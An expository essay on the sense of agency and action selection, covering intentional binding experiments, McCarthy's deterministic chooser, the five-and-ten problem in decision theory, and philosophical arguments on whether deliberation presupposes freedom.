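# The sense of agency and its role in selecting actions

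## The question, its terms and how a feeling of control is measured

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. It accompanies most of what people do while awake, but they notice it mainly when something goes wrong, as when a familiar switch stops working. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how it arises and how illness disturbs it. Philosophers have been interested in it for longer, because choosing feels like having real alternatives. Another question is whether a system that selects actions needs this experience, benefits from it without needing it, or has it only as a by-product.

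A woman who feels cold in her office could put on a jumper or turn up the thermostat, and she turns up the thermostat. Action selection is the process by which a person, animal or machine comes to perform one action out of those it could perform. The woman also has some idea of how far the temperature depends on the thermostat. This is a control estimate, a quantity, conscious or not, that represents how far outcomes depend on one's own actions. It can be badly wrong, since the thermostat may control nothing. It may also seem to her that she decided to turn up the thermostat when she could have put on the jumper instead. That experience is the sense of choosing, the part of the sense of agency that concerns the decision.

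These can occur separately. If she turns the dial absent-mindedly while reading, she has selected an action with hardly any sense of choosing it. If she knows that the dial is a dummy and turns it anyway out of irritation, the choice can feel entirely hers even though her control estimate is near zero. The sense of choosing also differs from treating options as open, which means representing them as actions one might still perform, whatever physics has fixed. She must represent both the jumper and the dial somehow to compare them, but this does not imply that she feels anything about it.

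Metaphysical free will is the power to have done otherwise with the past and the laws of nature unchanged. This section leaves open whether anyone has it. Even if the state of the universe long ago fixed that she would turn the dial, something in her brain still had to register the cold, bring two remedies to mind and favour one of them. One can still ask whether that process would have run as well without a feeling of choosing. The same question arises, and the same experiments bear on it, if a chance event in her brain determined which remedy she chose. A feature is functionally necessary for a task if no system of the kind in question could do the task without it. The way to test this is to look for a system that does the task but lacks the feature, which doesn't require knowing whether determinism is true. Finding that the feeling of choosing is necessary would not show that people have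 free will, because a feeling could be indispensable and still misrepresent the world.

### Four claims about what the feeling does

Someone who thinks that the feeling of control matters for action could mean several things. In order of decreasing strength:

1. The feeling is necessary for any selection of actions.
2. The feeling is necessary only for selection that compares the consequences of different actions.
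3. The feeling is useful but dispensable. Systems that have it choose or learn better, and others manage without it.
4. The feeling is a by-product. The processes that select and monitor actions produce it, and it contributes nothing in return.

One clear case of a creature selecting an action with no feeling of control would refute the strongest claim. The claim about comparing consequences would survive if all such cases turned out to be reflexes or habits. Showing that the feeling is useful requires comparing performance with and without it while holding everything else constant, which is hard to do in a brain. In *Human volition*, the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard attributes the experience of intending and controlling an action to the same network of areas that generates the information for the action. An injury that removes the experience is therefore likely to disturb that information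 too. The by-product claim is hard to refute for the same reason.

Each claim can concern the feeling of control or only the unfelt computation underlying it. An animal that must learn which of its movements bring food may well need a control estimate, but this does not show that it must feel in control. Comparing consequences could require a control estimate even if the feeling of control has no effect.

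### Feeling, judgement and what the control is over

Researchers divide the sense of agency into a feeling of agency, which is immediate and accompanies the action, and a judgement of agency, which is a reflective conclusion about whether one produced an action or an outcome. Pizzolla, Marotta and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue*, attribute the feeling mainly to sensorimotor prediction, in which a comparator checks the predicted sensory result of a movement against the actual one. Beliefs, context and culture also shape the judgement. The two usually agree, but Pizzolla and colleagues point to patients whose bodily sensations of control conflict with their explicit judgements. They also distinguish agency from self-efficacy, a belief about one's abilities ("I think I can lift the cup"), and from autonomy, the degree to which an action fits one's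 own values.

Authorship is the fact of having produced an action, and a judgement about it can be right or wrong. If the sun comes out just after the woman turns her dummy dial, she may credit herself with the warmth, although all she did was turn the dial.

Agency can also be divided by what the person controls. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) distinguishes agency over decisions (choosing to use the dial), bodily movements (turning the wrist) and outcomes (warming the room). According to Kong, research has focused mainly on outcomes, movements have had moderate attention, and work on decisions is "almost absent". The standard experiment helps explain this, since it has one button and one tone, and participants have little to decide except when to press. Yet people can make decisions without moving, as when they deliberately refrain from doing something. A person's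 decision can also be interfered with while they keep full control of the movement and its effects. Kong is concerned here with generative AI, because a chatbot can shape which options a user considers before the user acts.

The complaint of neglect is fair, but Kong's paper so far offers predictions and no new data. One prediction is that suggestions from an AI system will lower people's ratings of having originated a decision but leave measures of outcome control unchanged. The most direct behavioural evidence that Kong cites is an experiment in which participants reported about as much agency over a sound when they believed that a thought of theirs had triggered it as when they believed that a movement had. This shows a sense of agency without movement, but the participants were still rating their control over a sound, which is an outcome.

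Measuring the decision level also requires careful wording. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a paper on magicians who steer a spectator's choice, separates three reports that sound alike: "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided". A person may agree with the first and disagree with the third. The sense of choosing, as defined above, combines the first two and does not cover outside influence.

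### Ratings and intentional binding

The obvious way to measure the sense of agency is to ask participants to rate on a scale how far they felt in control, or to answer yes or no to whether they caused something. Their answers capture the judgement of agency and share its weaknesses, because people reflect before they answer and tend to claim more agency when things have gone well.

Researchers can use intentional binding to measure the sense of agency without asking people about it. Intentional binding is the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras first reported it in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002), using a clock procedure adapted from Benjamin Libet's work on the timing of conscious intentions. Nine volunteers watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. In some blocks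 they pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed it. In others they heard a tone and reported its time. The experimenters then made each key press produce a tone 250 milliseconds (ms) later, and the volunteers reported the time of either the press or the tone. For comparison, the experimenters used magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex to make the volunteers' hands twitch involuntarily, and followed the twitch with the same tone.

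The table gives the average error of these judgements in milliseconds. A plus sign means people placed the event too late, and a minus sign means they placed it too early.

| Event judged | Event alone | Action and tone together | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +6 | +21 | +15 |
| Tone after the key press | +15 | −31 | −46 |
| Involuntary twitch | +83 | +56 | −27 |
| Tone after the twitch | +15 | +46 | +31 |

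Binding is the shift of the action minus the shift of the tone. For the voluntary press this is 15 − (−46) = 61 ms. When the press and tone occurred separately, the errors in judging their times imply a perceived gap of 250 + 15 − 6 = 259 ms. When the press produced the tone, the perceived gap was 250 − 31 − 21 = 198 ms. For the twitch, binding was −27 − 31 = −58 ms, so the events seemed further apart. A click from the stimulator that moved no muscle left the perceived gap almost unchanged. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific process that ties intentional actions to their effects. Many researchers have since used binding as a measure of agency because it does not require participants to think about agency.

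A quicker version drops the clock and has participants estimate, in milliseconds, the interval between the action and its effect. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) insist in *The sense of agency in near and far space* that a person who calls a 250 ms interval 200 ms has only misjudged it. Her estimate shows binding if it is shorter than her baseline, which is the estimate she gives for the same interval when she did not voluntarily start it.

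### Agency or perceived causation?

The twitch in the original experiment was unintended, but it was also harder to predict than the key press. It came at a random moment between 2.5 and 8 seconds into the trial, while people know roughly when they are about to press a key. Prediction made a large difference in Haggard and colleagues' second experiment, where the tone shifted by 97 ms towards the action when the delay was fixed at 250 ms, but by only 32 ms when the delay varied from trial to trial.

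Critics proposed that binding reflects perceived causation. On this view, the brain draws together in time any events that it takes to have a common cause, and one's own action is just a very good example of a cause. *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a NeuroBanter blog post by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, explains that binding should then occur even without an intention. Seth and his co-workers tested this in virtual reality. In the experiments reported in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019), participants pressed a virtual button, watched a replay of a virtual hand pressing it, or saw the button go down by itself. Their estimates of the delay before the tone were equally short whether they pressed the button or watched the hand press it, and watching the hand gave shorter estimates than seeing the button move by itself.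 In a follow-up, participants reported more agency when they had pressed the button themselves, so the ratings distinguished acting from watching even though binding did not.

*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (Legaspi and Toyoizumi, 2019) offers an explanation for the repulsion after a twitch, which otherwise looks like a problem for the critics. In the model, people who take one event to have caused another adjust the perceived gap towards the gap they expect between cause and effect. People notice a twitch late, by 83 ms in the table, so the gap after it starts out too short and the adjustment lengthens it. The model gets the direction right for both kinds of movement, but the sizes fit less well. The gap after a key press shrank to 198 ms and the gap after a twitch grew to 240 ms, yet a pull towards one shared value should not make the twitch gap the longer of the two.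 With nine volunteers, this reversal may be noise.

A better-controlled test would keep the finger movement and remove only the intention. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of ‘Intentional’ Binding*, with two experiments of 43 participants each. Participants pressed a key themselves, an experimenter pushed their finger down on it, or an external event replaced the press. A cue made this first event about equally predictable in all three conditions. A tone followed it in one experiment and a light in the other.

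The defenders' reply came from Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, who repeated the virtual-reality study three times with 26 participants each and could not reproduce its main result. The average estimates from both teams, in milliseconds, are these:

| Experiment | Own press | Passive comparison | No hand involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, tone | 287 | 303 (finger pushed) | 336 |
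| Kong and colleagues, light | 245 | 238 (finger pushed) | 274 |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, first | 271 | 335 (hand watched) | 308 |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, second | 315 | 351 (hand watched) | 346 |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, third | 378 | 410 (hand watched) | 411 |

Both teams assessed their differences with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. By convention, a value above 3 counts as substantial evidence for an effect and a value below 1/3 as substantial evidence against it. When Kong and colleagues compared participants' own presses with pushed-finger presses, they obtained 0.82 with the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 with the light, which favours no difference. The light result remains substantial only for expected effects on a scale of about 57 ms or more, so intention could have contributed 20 or 30 ms without being detected.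 Wiesing and Zimmermann found that participants' own presses bound more strongly than watched ones every time, with Bayes factors of about 3,194, 9.5 and 4.1, and they conclude that intention does drive binding.

Their data do not quite support that conclusion. Participants who watched the virtual hand kept their own hand still, so they lacked the sensations of a moving arm as well as the intention to move it. When Kong and colleagues supplied the movement without the intention, most of the difference disappeared. The two sets of results are compatible if moving one's own body shortens the perceived interval and intending the movement adds little. Wiesing and Zimmermann's results do count against Suzuki and colleagues' finding that watching a hand is enough, since a watched hand never produced reliably shorter estimates than a button that moved by itself. It remains unclear why the original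 study had a different result. Wiesing and Zimmermann first suspected that participants' estimates had drifted towards the average interval and masked a difference, but their second experiment did not support that idea, and they now tentatively attribute the discrepancy to the hand-tracking equipment.

The way people report an interval adds further uncertainty. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) asked people online either to type an estimate of an interval or to reproduce it with two key presses. The two methods gave different and often opposite patterns across delays from 0.2 to 2.6 seconds. Silver and colleagues had to exclude about a third of their participants, which is a reason for caution about measuring such small effects outside a laboratory.

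Even a perfectly reliable binding effect would reveal little about the sense of choosing, because binding concerns the link between an action and its outcome. Toida notes that having more options increased binding in one study, while in another the freedom to choose changed people's ratings but not binding. Pech, Berry and Cleeremans varied both choice and predictability in *The role of intentionality, predictability and their interactions on the markers of voluntary action*. Participants freely chose one of nine words, selected the word indicated by a cue, or watched the computer select one. The picture that followed matched the selected word always, a third of the time or a ninth of the time. Participants' ratings depended on choice, while binding depended on how predictable the picture was.

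Many researchers nonetheless use binding to measure the immediate feeling of agency and ratings to measure the judgement. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) takes this approach with participants who gave instructions to a computer that then acted for them. The participants showed no binding for the final outcome, yet judged that they had caused it when the outcome was meaningful and the instruction specific. Didion and colleagues infer that people judged themselves responsible without feeling responsible. Kong, Vernet and Farnè object to this kind of inference in general, because a measure can be implicit, in that participants aren't asked about agency, without measuring an implicit form of agency. Didion and colleagues' participants may have felt in control of the outcome and perceived its timing accurately. A drop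 in binding alone shows that an action and its effect seem less close in time, and researchers need other evidence to show that anyone felt less in control.

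## Why comparing options means treating more than one as possible

Suppose the woman in the cold office picks whichever remedy will leave her warmer. To find out that the thermostat is the better one, she has to work out how warm the jumper would make her, although she is not going to put it on. Similarly, any procedure that picks the action with the best consequences must work out the consequences of actions it will not take. It must therefore represent those actions as available, even if its own workings settle from the start which action it will pick. To represent only the action it was going to take, it would need that action to be identified in advance, but identifying the action is the purpose of running the procedure. This is the best argument that choosing requires some kind of openness.

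Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, describe the same requirement in terms of copies. A deliberating agent copies its model of the world once for each action it is considering, and in each copy it models itself performing that action. In their example, an agent chooses between walking to campus and taking the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8, exercise is worth +5 and getting wet is worth −10, so a walk is worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry. Its expected value is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3. Someone who takes the bus for this reason has relied on a figure for a walk that never happened. The requirement concerns only how a system stores and reuses information. Brains and ordinary computers copy information so easily that this step is easy to overlook, but quantum mechanics forbids the perfect copying of an unknown quantum state, and Adlam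 and colleagues argue that a purely quantum system therefore could not deliberate.

### McCarthy's deterministic chooser

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, put the argument into formulas in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002). He divides a chooser into one part that computes the possible actions and their consequences, and another that decides which action is preferable and does it.

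His notation, the situation calculus, is a logical language for reasoning about actions. Result(e, s) is the situation that follows if event e happens in situation s. Many events could happen in s, and the definition of Result does not fix which one does, so the theory branches. Occurs(e, s) means that e really does happen in s, in which case the next situation is Result(e, s). For an actor with two available actions, a1 and a2, McCarthy's two formulas are in essence:

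```
Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)
```

The actor chooses the action whose result it prefers, and the chosen action is the one that happens. Adding these formulas to the branching theory makes it deterministic.

McCarthy's worked case is "greedy John", who prefers any situation in which he is richer. In situation S0, John can do A1 or A2:

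```
Result(A1, S0) = S1        Wealth(John, S1) = $2 million
Result(A2, S0) = S2        Wealth(John, S2) = $1 million
```

John prefers S1 to S2, so Choose gives A1, and it follows that Occurs(Does(John, A1), S0). No other outcome is consistent with the formulas. Yet the derivation relies on S2, which never comes about. Without the line Result(A2, S0) = S2, Choose would have nothing to compare with the two million. McCarthy adds that S1 and S2, as the chooser computes them, are rough sketches containing what it needs for its decision, not complete states of the world.

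McCarthy calls this free will, but it is much less than metaphysical free will, since everything John does is determined. It also does not require John to be aware of having a choice, because the formulas do not include what he knows about his own options. McCarthy says that a system can meet his condition without being conscious of its free will or able to report it. Chess programs meet it because they compare the consequences of different moves, though he does not think they are conscious of doing so. In his view, the human sensation of free will is an additional feature that arises because people can introspect on the stage at which they have identified their options.

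In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) argued that it is useful for an agent to consider its options as a set. A typical chess program never does this, because it scores its legal moves one by one. A human player notices when a position is "cramped", with few moves that are not disastrous, and tries to cramp the opponent. Similarly, a robot that could notice it had too few options could arrange to have more next time. McCarthy calls this being conscious of one's choices, but his examples require only that the agent represent its own set of options, which it could do without any subjective experience.

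### From "reachable" to "I could"

In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, tries to explain the feeling itself. He starts from a simple planning program that has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that turn one state into another. The program labels a state "reachable" once it has found a way to get there. It does this by chaining actions together, just as a driver who knows the way from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley knows a way from San Jose to Berkeley. When the goal gets the label, the program has a plan. The chains must begin somewhere, so the program has to treat its elementary actions as reachable from the start.

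Yudkowsky proposes that the human brain runs an instinctive planner of this kind and that "I could" is what its label feels like from the inside. People do not experience it as a label, and the possibilities seem to them to be out in the world. The planner must also mark states it has ruled out. He suggests that when people hear that the world is deterministic, they take this to mean that every action but one carries that mark, which seems to contradict their feeling that they could do several things. On his account, determinism is compatible with that feeling, because "I could jump off that cliff" means that I would get to the bottom if I chose to jump. This can be true even if it is physically impossible that I will choose to.

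Part of this repeats McCarthy's argument that a planner has to suppose various outputs and trace what would follow from each. The rest is a conjecture about human psychology, for which Yudkowsky offers no experiment. A planner written in fifty lines of code can use the same labels, and if it feels nothing, the label alone is not enough to produce a feeling. His account may still explain why the sense of choosing is a sense that several actions are available, but not why people feel anything when their planners apply the label. In a companion post, *The Ultimate Source* (2008), he adds that the feeling also depends on not yet knowing what one will decide.

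### Selecting without comparing

The argument applies only to systems that compare options, and many systems select actions without doing so. An animal with a blink reflex protects its eye without weighing the alternative. McCarthy contrasts this with an animal that decides whether to go through some bushes by weighing the advantages against the danger to its eyes. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly probably does not consider what would happen if it left the fly alone, though McCarthy calls this his prejudice and describes an experiment that could refute it. People often practise an action until it becomes a habit so that they can respond at once, because comparing consequences is too slow. Selecting an action therefore does not always require representing alternatives, even unfelt ones.

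The usual program for noughts and crosses compares its possible moves, but a program that looked up the right move for each position in a table would play identically without comparing any. Ken Thompson built chess programs that use such tables for endgames with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy concludes that his condition depends on a system's internal structure and not just on its behaviour.

Someone has to fill in the table, however. Thompson did so by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from finished positions, so the options were compared in advance and the table stores the results. Many habits also come from an earlier comparison, since the person once thought about what to do. The blink reflex need not, because animals that blinked kept their eyesight and left more offspring without any animal ever having to represent the option of not blinking.

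Tables also have a practical limit. McCarthy judged direct lookup infeasible for chess positions with more than five pieces and conjectured that any successful program for the full game must compare alternatives. Tables now cover seven pieces, but a game starts with thirty-two. In Adlam and colleagues' example of choosing between walking and taking the bus, a table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, deadlines and goals, and an agent using it could only interpolate from those entries when a new combination came up. They infer that an agent that does well across many complex environments must have a model that predicts the outcome of each action.

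This argument about resources supports only the claim that comparison is the only practical method in complicated surroundings, not that it is the only possible one. It is also less decisive for trained neural networks than Adlam and colleagues suggest. They cite a proof that any system that performs long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain a predictive model of its environment, and they take sufficiently trained networks to model several choices. But a network could contain information about what each action would do without considering the alternatives every time it acts.

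A chooser can also settle for an option that is good enough. McCarthy mentions that a chess program may take the first such move it finds. If the first move it examines passes the test, it never examines a second. The program must still be able to reject a move, but on a given occasion it may represent only one option. The full argument holds for choosers that look for the best action.

Behaviour can provide some evidence of comparison if the test includes situations for which the animal cannot have stored an answer. McCarthy proposed such a test for apes. The ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off that side of a shelf. The prize then bounces off six adjustable baffles and lands with either the ape or a rival. If an ape trained on 32 of the 64 possible baffle settings succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it was predicting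 the bounces.

### The five-and-ten problem

Greedy John has an easy task because McCarthy supplies him with the Result lines. A chooser that is part of the world it reasons about has to work out those lines itself, and in doing so it may discover its own decision. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, so her choice is just another fact about it. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to choose a better one than the rest.

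The difficulty appears even in a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants money and reasons by formal proof. It knows its own program and knows that it will receive whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof.

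The explanation requires two pieces of logic. First, in formal logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so any conditional whose first part is false is true, including "if 2 + 2 = 5, I get nothing". Second, by Löb's theorem, if a suitable formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

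1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, which makes the first half of P true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is a conditional with a false first part, and this is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent knows both programs and can prove this statement by following steps 1 to 3.
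5. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. P is true because the agent acts on it, so further thought would not help. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. *5 and 10*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal version in which an agent that knows it always takes the larger sum concludes that if it took the $5, $5 would have to be the larger sum.

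Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes the $10 only by default. An agent that tried short proofs first and acted on whatever it found would take the $10 here, since proving that the $10 pays 10 is very easy. But if the world paid the same amounts in a more complicated way, the proofs of the real payoffs would be longer, while the spurious proofs would stay short. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that for a closely related agent to have this problem, it must know the order in which it would find proofs, and in particular that it would find a proof of "if I take the 10, I get 0" before a proof of any other payoff.

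Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the problem. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If the agent is certain that it will not do A, this is 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the probability is defined but may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It keeps going left because it expects that if it went right, it would be malfunctioning and disaster would follow. The agent could learn what happens by occasionally trying every action at random, but the consequences of a random act may differ from those of a settled policy. For example, an interviewer who can read a prospective security guard's character may overlook the possibility of one random theft, but will not hire someone who steals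 as a rule.

### The chicken rule and the meaning of "if"

Benson-Tilsen describes a patch by Vladimir Nesov called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks, for each action, whether it can prove that it will not take that action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes the action. As long as the agent's logic proves only true statements, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make its conclusion false. The agent therefore cannot prove that it will leave the $10 on the table, which removes the basis for the spurious conditional. The patched agent is still deterministic and takes the $10 every time, but it cannot prove in advance that it will leave the $5, so both options remain open as far as its own proofs are concerned.

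Benson-Tilsen also proves that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, something like this rule is the only way to guarantee the best result. Such an agent must begin by looking, for every action, for a proof that the action has the highest possible payoff. He is unhappy with this solution because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, it might delete the rule if it could edit its program, and the rule does not extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

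A different response is that the fault lies in reading "if" as logical implication. When someone is going to take the $5, that reading makes "if I took the $10, I would have $0" just as true as "if I took the $10, I would have $10", which is not what people mean by such sentences. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that implication and the intuitive conditional can differ. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, show that the mismatch persists even where an agent evaluates its own actions correctly. They use a proof-based procedure to find the best action for a different agent, one that always plays Low, in a game where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med, because the other agent never plays Med and so the implication "if it plays Med, it gets 3" is true.

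McCarthy's earlier paper defines "can" without using implication. He models the world as a network of simple machines that send one another signals. To find out what one machine can do, he cuts its output wires and feeds in any signals he likes instead. In his example, three machines start in state 0. Machine 1 sends the signal 2, which puts machine 2 in state 2, and machine 2 can never return to a lower state. If machine 1 had sent the signal 1, machine 2 would have gone to state 1. So machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1 but won't, even though everything in the network is determined. Machine 3 cannot put machine 2 in state 1, because the signal from machine 1 takes machine 2 past that state whatever machine 3 sends.

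Disconnecting the agent's output also solves the five-and-ten problem. If we replace that output with "take the 10", the payoff is 10, whatever the agent can prove about itself. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account of rational choice, works this way. Soares and Fallenstein object that it fails when an agent faces an exact copy of itself. In their example, two such agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. With the copy's action held fixed, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. Many decision theorists accept this result and consider defection rational.

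This dispute explains why researchers kept working with proofs about an agent's own program. Benson-Tilsen says a simpler method would value the actions correctly in his examples, but he uses implication because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves. An agent without copies can avoid the five-and-ten problem by treating its own action as a free input while it works out the consequences. People may do something similar. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone who is sure of taking the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, yet she still takes the $10. They think nobody yet understands how humans manage this. The formal repairs change which suppositions the agent can make without adding a feeling.

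### Illusion, assumption or truth

A chooser that represents several actions as open can be right even if the world is deterministic. In a deterministic world, only one action can follow from the exact past, so the openness of the others would be an illusion if the chooser represented them as possible given that past. But neither McCarthy's Result nor Yudkowsky's "reachable" refers to the exact past. In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky objects to giving the sensation of freedom a metaphysical meaning that it does not clearly have and then calling it false. Some people may also believe they have metaphysical free will, but that belief could be false without impairing their planning.

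Openness could instead be a working assumption. The chooser supposes that it takes an action, traces the consequences and then drops the supposition, much as a mathematician supposes that a theorem is false in order to prove it. The supposition doesn't have to be true, and the chooser doesn't have to believe it. This reading fits McCarthy's description of the branching theory as a computational device, and it is enough for the argument from comparison.

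In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) makes the stronger claim that the alternatives are real at the level of agents. He distinguishes what is possible given a system's complete physical state from what is possible given a coarser description in terms of its beliefs and goals. Many physical states fit the same coarse description. The woman in the office is cold, knows about the jumper and the thermostat, and has not made up her mind. Some of the physical states that fit this description lead her to choose the jumper, and others lead her to choose the thermostat. Relative to the description, she can do either, although her actual physical state leads to only one. List adds that economists and political scientists cannot explain what people do without assuming that people have options, and he takes this as evidence that the options are real.

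List attributes alternatives to fewer systems than McCarthy does. A chess computer can be described as choosing between moves or as following a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. List finds the second description just as adequate and by some standards simpler, so he does not credit the computer with free will. He says the same of a thermostat. In a footnote he allows that the choice may remain if stating the rule requires the program's original goal. The argument from comparison does not depend on who is right about the label, because a chess program that searches through moves has to represent the ones it rejects.

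A coarse description leaves more than one outcome possible even for things that make no choices. If we know only that someone tossed a coin, heads and tails are both possible. List therefore needs his other two conditions, that the system acts on beliefs and goals and that these control what it does. His account also does not provide metaphysical free will, since the woman would have reached for the jumper only if her physical state had been different. He would reply that free will is not a matter of physical states. He also separates free will from the experience of it, and holds that a system could have either without the other.

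In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) arrive at similar alternatives without coarse descriptions. Their theoretical agent assigns probabilities to whole universes that contain it, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. It evaluates an action by treating it as evidence, setting aside the universes in which it would do something else and calculating the reward it can expect in the rest. The real universe may be fixed and contain only one of these actions, but the agent does not know which universe it is in or which program it is running. Several actions therefore remain "agentially possible", a notion the paper takes from List. The agent behaves as if its choice decided which universe it lived in. It never has to suppose that its program violates logic, because each action it considers belongs to some universe it has not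 ruled out.

The method requires the agent to stay uncertain about what it will do, and it can fail if the agent believes that any departure from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Such an agent never departs from that behaviour, so it never learns that the belief is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, some beliefs of this kind make the policy look best to the agent that holds them. The agent in the five-and-ten problem is stuck in a similar way, because it takes the $5 every time and never sees what it would have received by taking the $10.

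## Whether a chooser must believe that it is free

The agent in the five-and-ten problem fails because of what it can prove about itself. People also have beliefs about themselves, and some believe that earlier events determine everything they do. Suppose the woman in the cold office believes this. She still has to decide between the jumper and the thermostat. Some philosophers think she contradicts herself in doing so, because she could not weigh the two actions unless she believed she was free to do either.

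The idea that a chooser must presuppose its own freedom goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that a rational being has a will of its own only "under the idea of freedom". It does not follow that anyone is free. *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (Kapitan, 1986) cites the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who thought that the presupposition might be an illusion. If it is, people must presuppose a falsehood whenever they think about what to do.

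Peter van Inwagen turned the idea into a charge against determinists in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). In outline:

1. Someone who deliberates about whether to do A or B shows by her behaviour that she believes she can do A and believes she can do B.
2. If determinism is true, she can do only one of them.
3. So a determinist who accepts step 2 has inconsistent beliefs whenever she deliberates.

Van Inwagen concludes that anyone who rejects free will faces "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency". Such people can plainly still make decisions, and he does not deny it. But if step 1 is true, deliberation requires a belief in freedom, and people who deny having that belief are wrong about their own minds.

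### What "I can do either" means

Kapitan found two mistakes in the quicker versions of this charge. The first is to assume that a determinist must believe of some particular option that it is determined. She believes that whatever she is going to do is already determined, but she need not believe this of either the jumper or the thermostat, just as someone who knows that one lottery ticket will win need not believe of any particular ticket that it is the winner. The second mistake is to confuse lacking a belief with believing the opposite. While she deliberates, the woman does not believe that anything determines her to put on the jumper, but she would contradict determinism only if she believed that nothing did.

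Kapitan concedes that, even with these corrections, she would be inconsistent if she positively assumed that each of her options was undetermined, since she knows that she will take one of them. The dispute therefore depends on what she means when she thinks that she can do either.

Kapitan's answer starts from a hiker at a fork in a path. A companion asks whether he knows of anything that will cause him to go left or right, and the hiker replies that as far as he can tell, it is entirely up to him. Kapitan takes "as far as he can tell" literally. On his analysis, an agent treats an action as open if she presumes that she would do it if and only if she chose to, and that nothing she takes herself to believe implies that she will do it or that she won't. A determinist can presume both without contradiction.

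His other example shows why the second presumption matters. Nadia, in an ice cream shop, would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it, but it gives her a rash, and she believes that her fear of the rash will cause her not to choose it. She therefore doesn't treat chocolate as open, which leaves 32 flavours. Suppose she believes an astrologer who tells her that she is already determined not to choose one of these, without saying which. If deliberating required her to believe that every option was undetermined, she could no longer rationally deliberate and would have to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, because Nadia is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and needs to think to make the best choice. A thorough determinist is in the same position, except that she believes she is determined not to choose 31 of the 32 flavours, without knowing which 31. Kapitan allows that people's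 intuitions may clash on this and that experimental psychology might have to settle it.

### The locked door

Van Inwagen gives an example in which not knowing which option is open is clearly not enough for deliberation. A man in a room with two doors believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he doesn't know which is which. As far as he knows, he could leave by either, yet it seems that he cannot deliberate about which to leave by. The determinist looks even worse off, because she believes that every option but one is closed to her in the same way.

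Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, replies with two conditions that he takes from the philosopher Derk Pereboom. The openness condition requires that the deliberator not be certain that she will do an action or certain that she won't, and that she not believe that anything she treats as settled rules it out. The efficacy condition requires her to believe that if she judged an action best after deliberating, then under normal conditions she would do it for that reason. The man in the room fails the efficacy condition, since he may judge the left-hand door best and find it locked. The woman in the office meets it, since she would put on the jumper if she judged it best, even if earlier events determine what she will judge.

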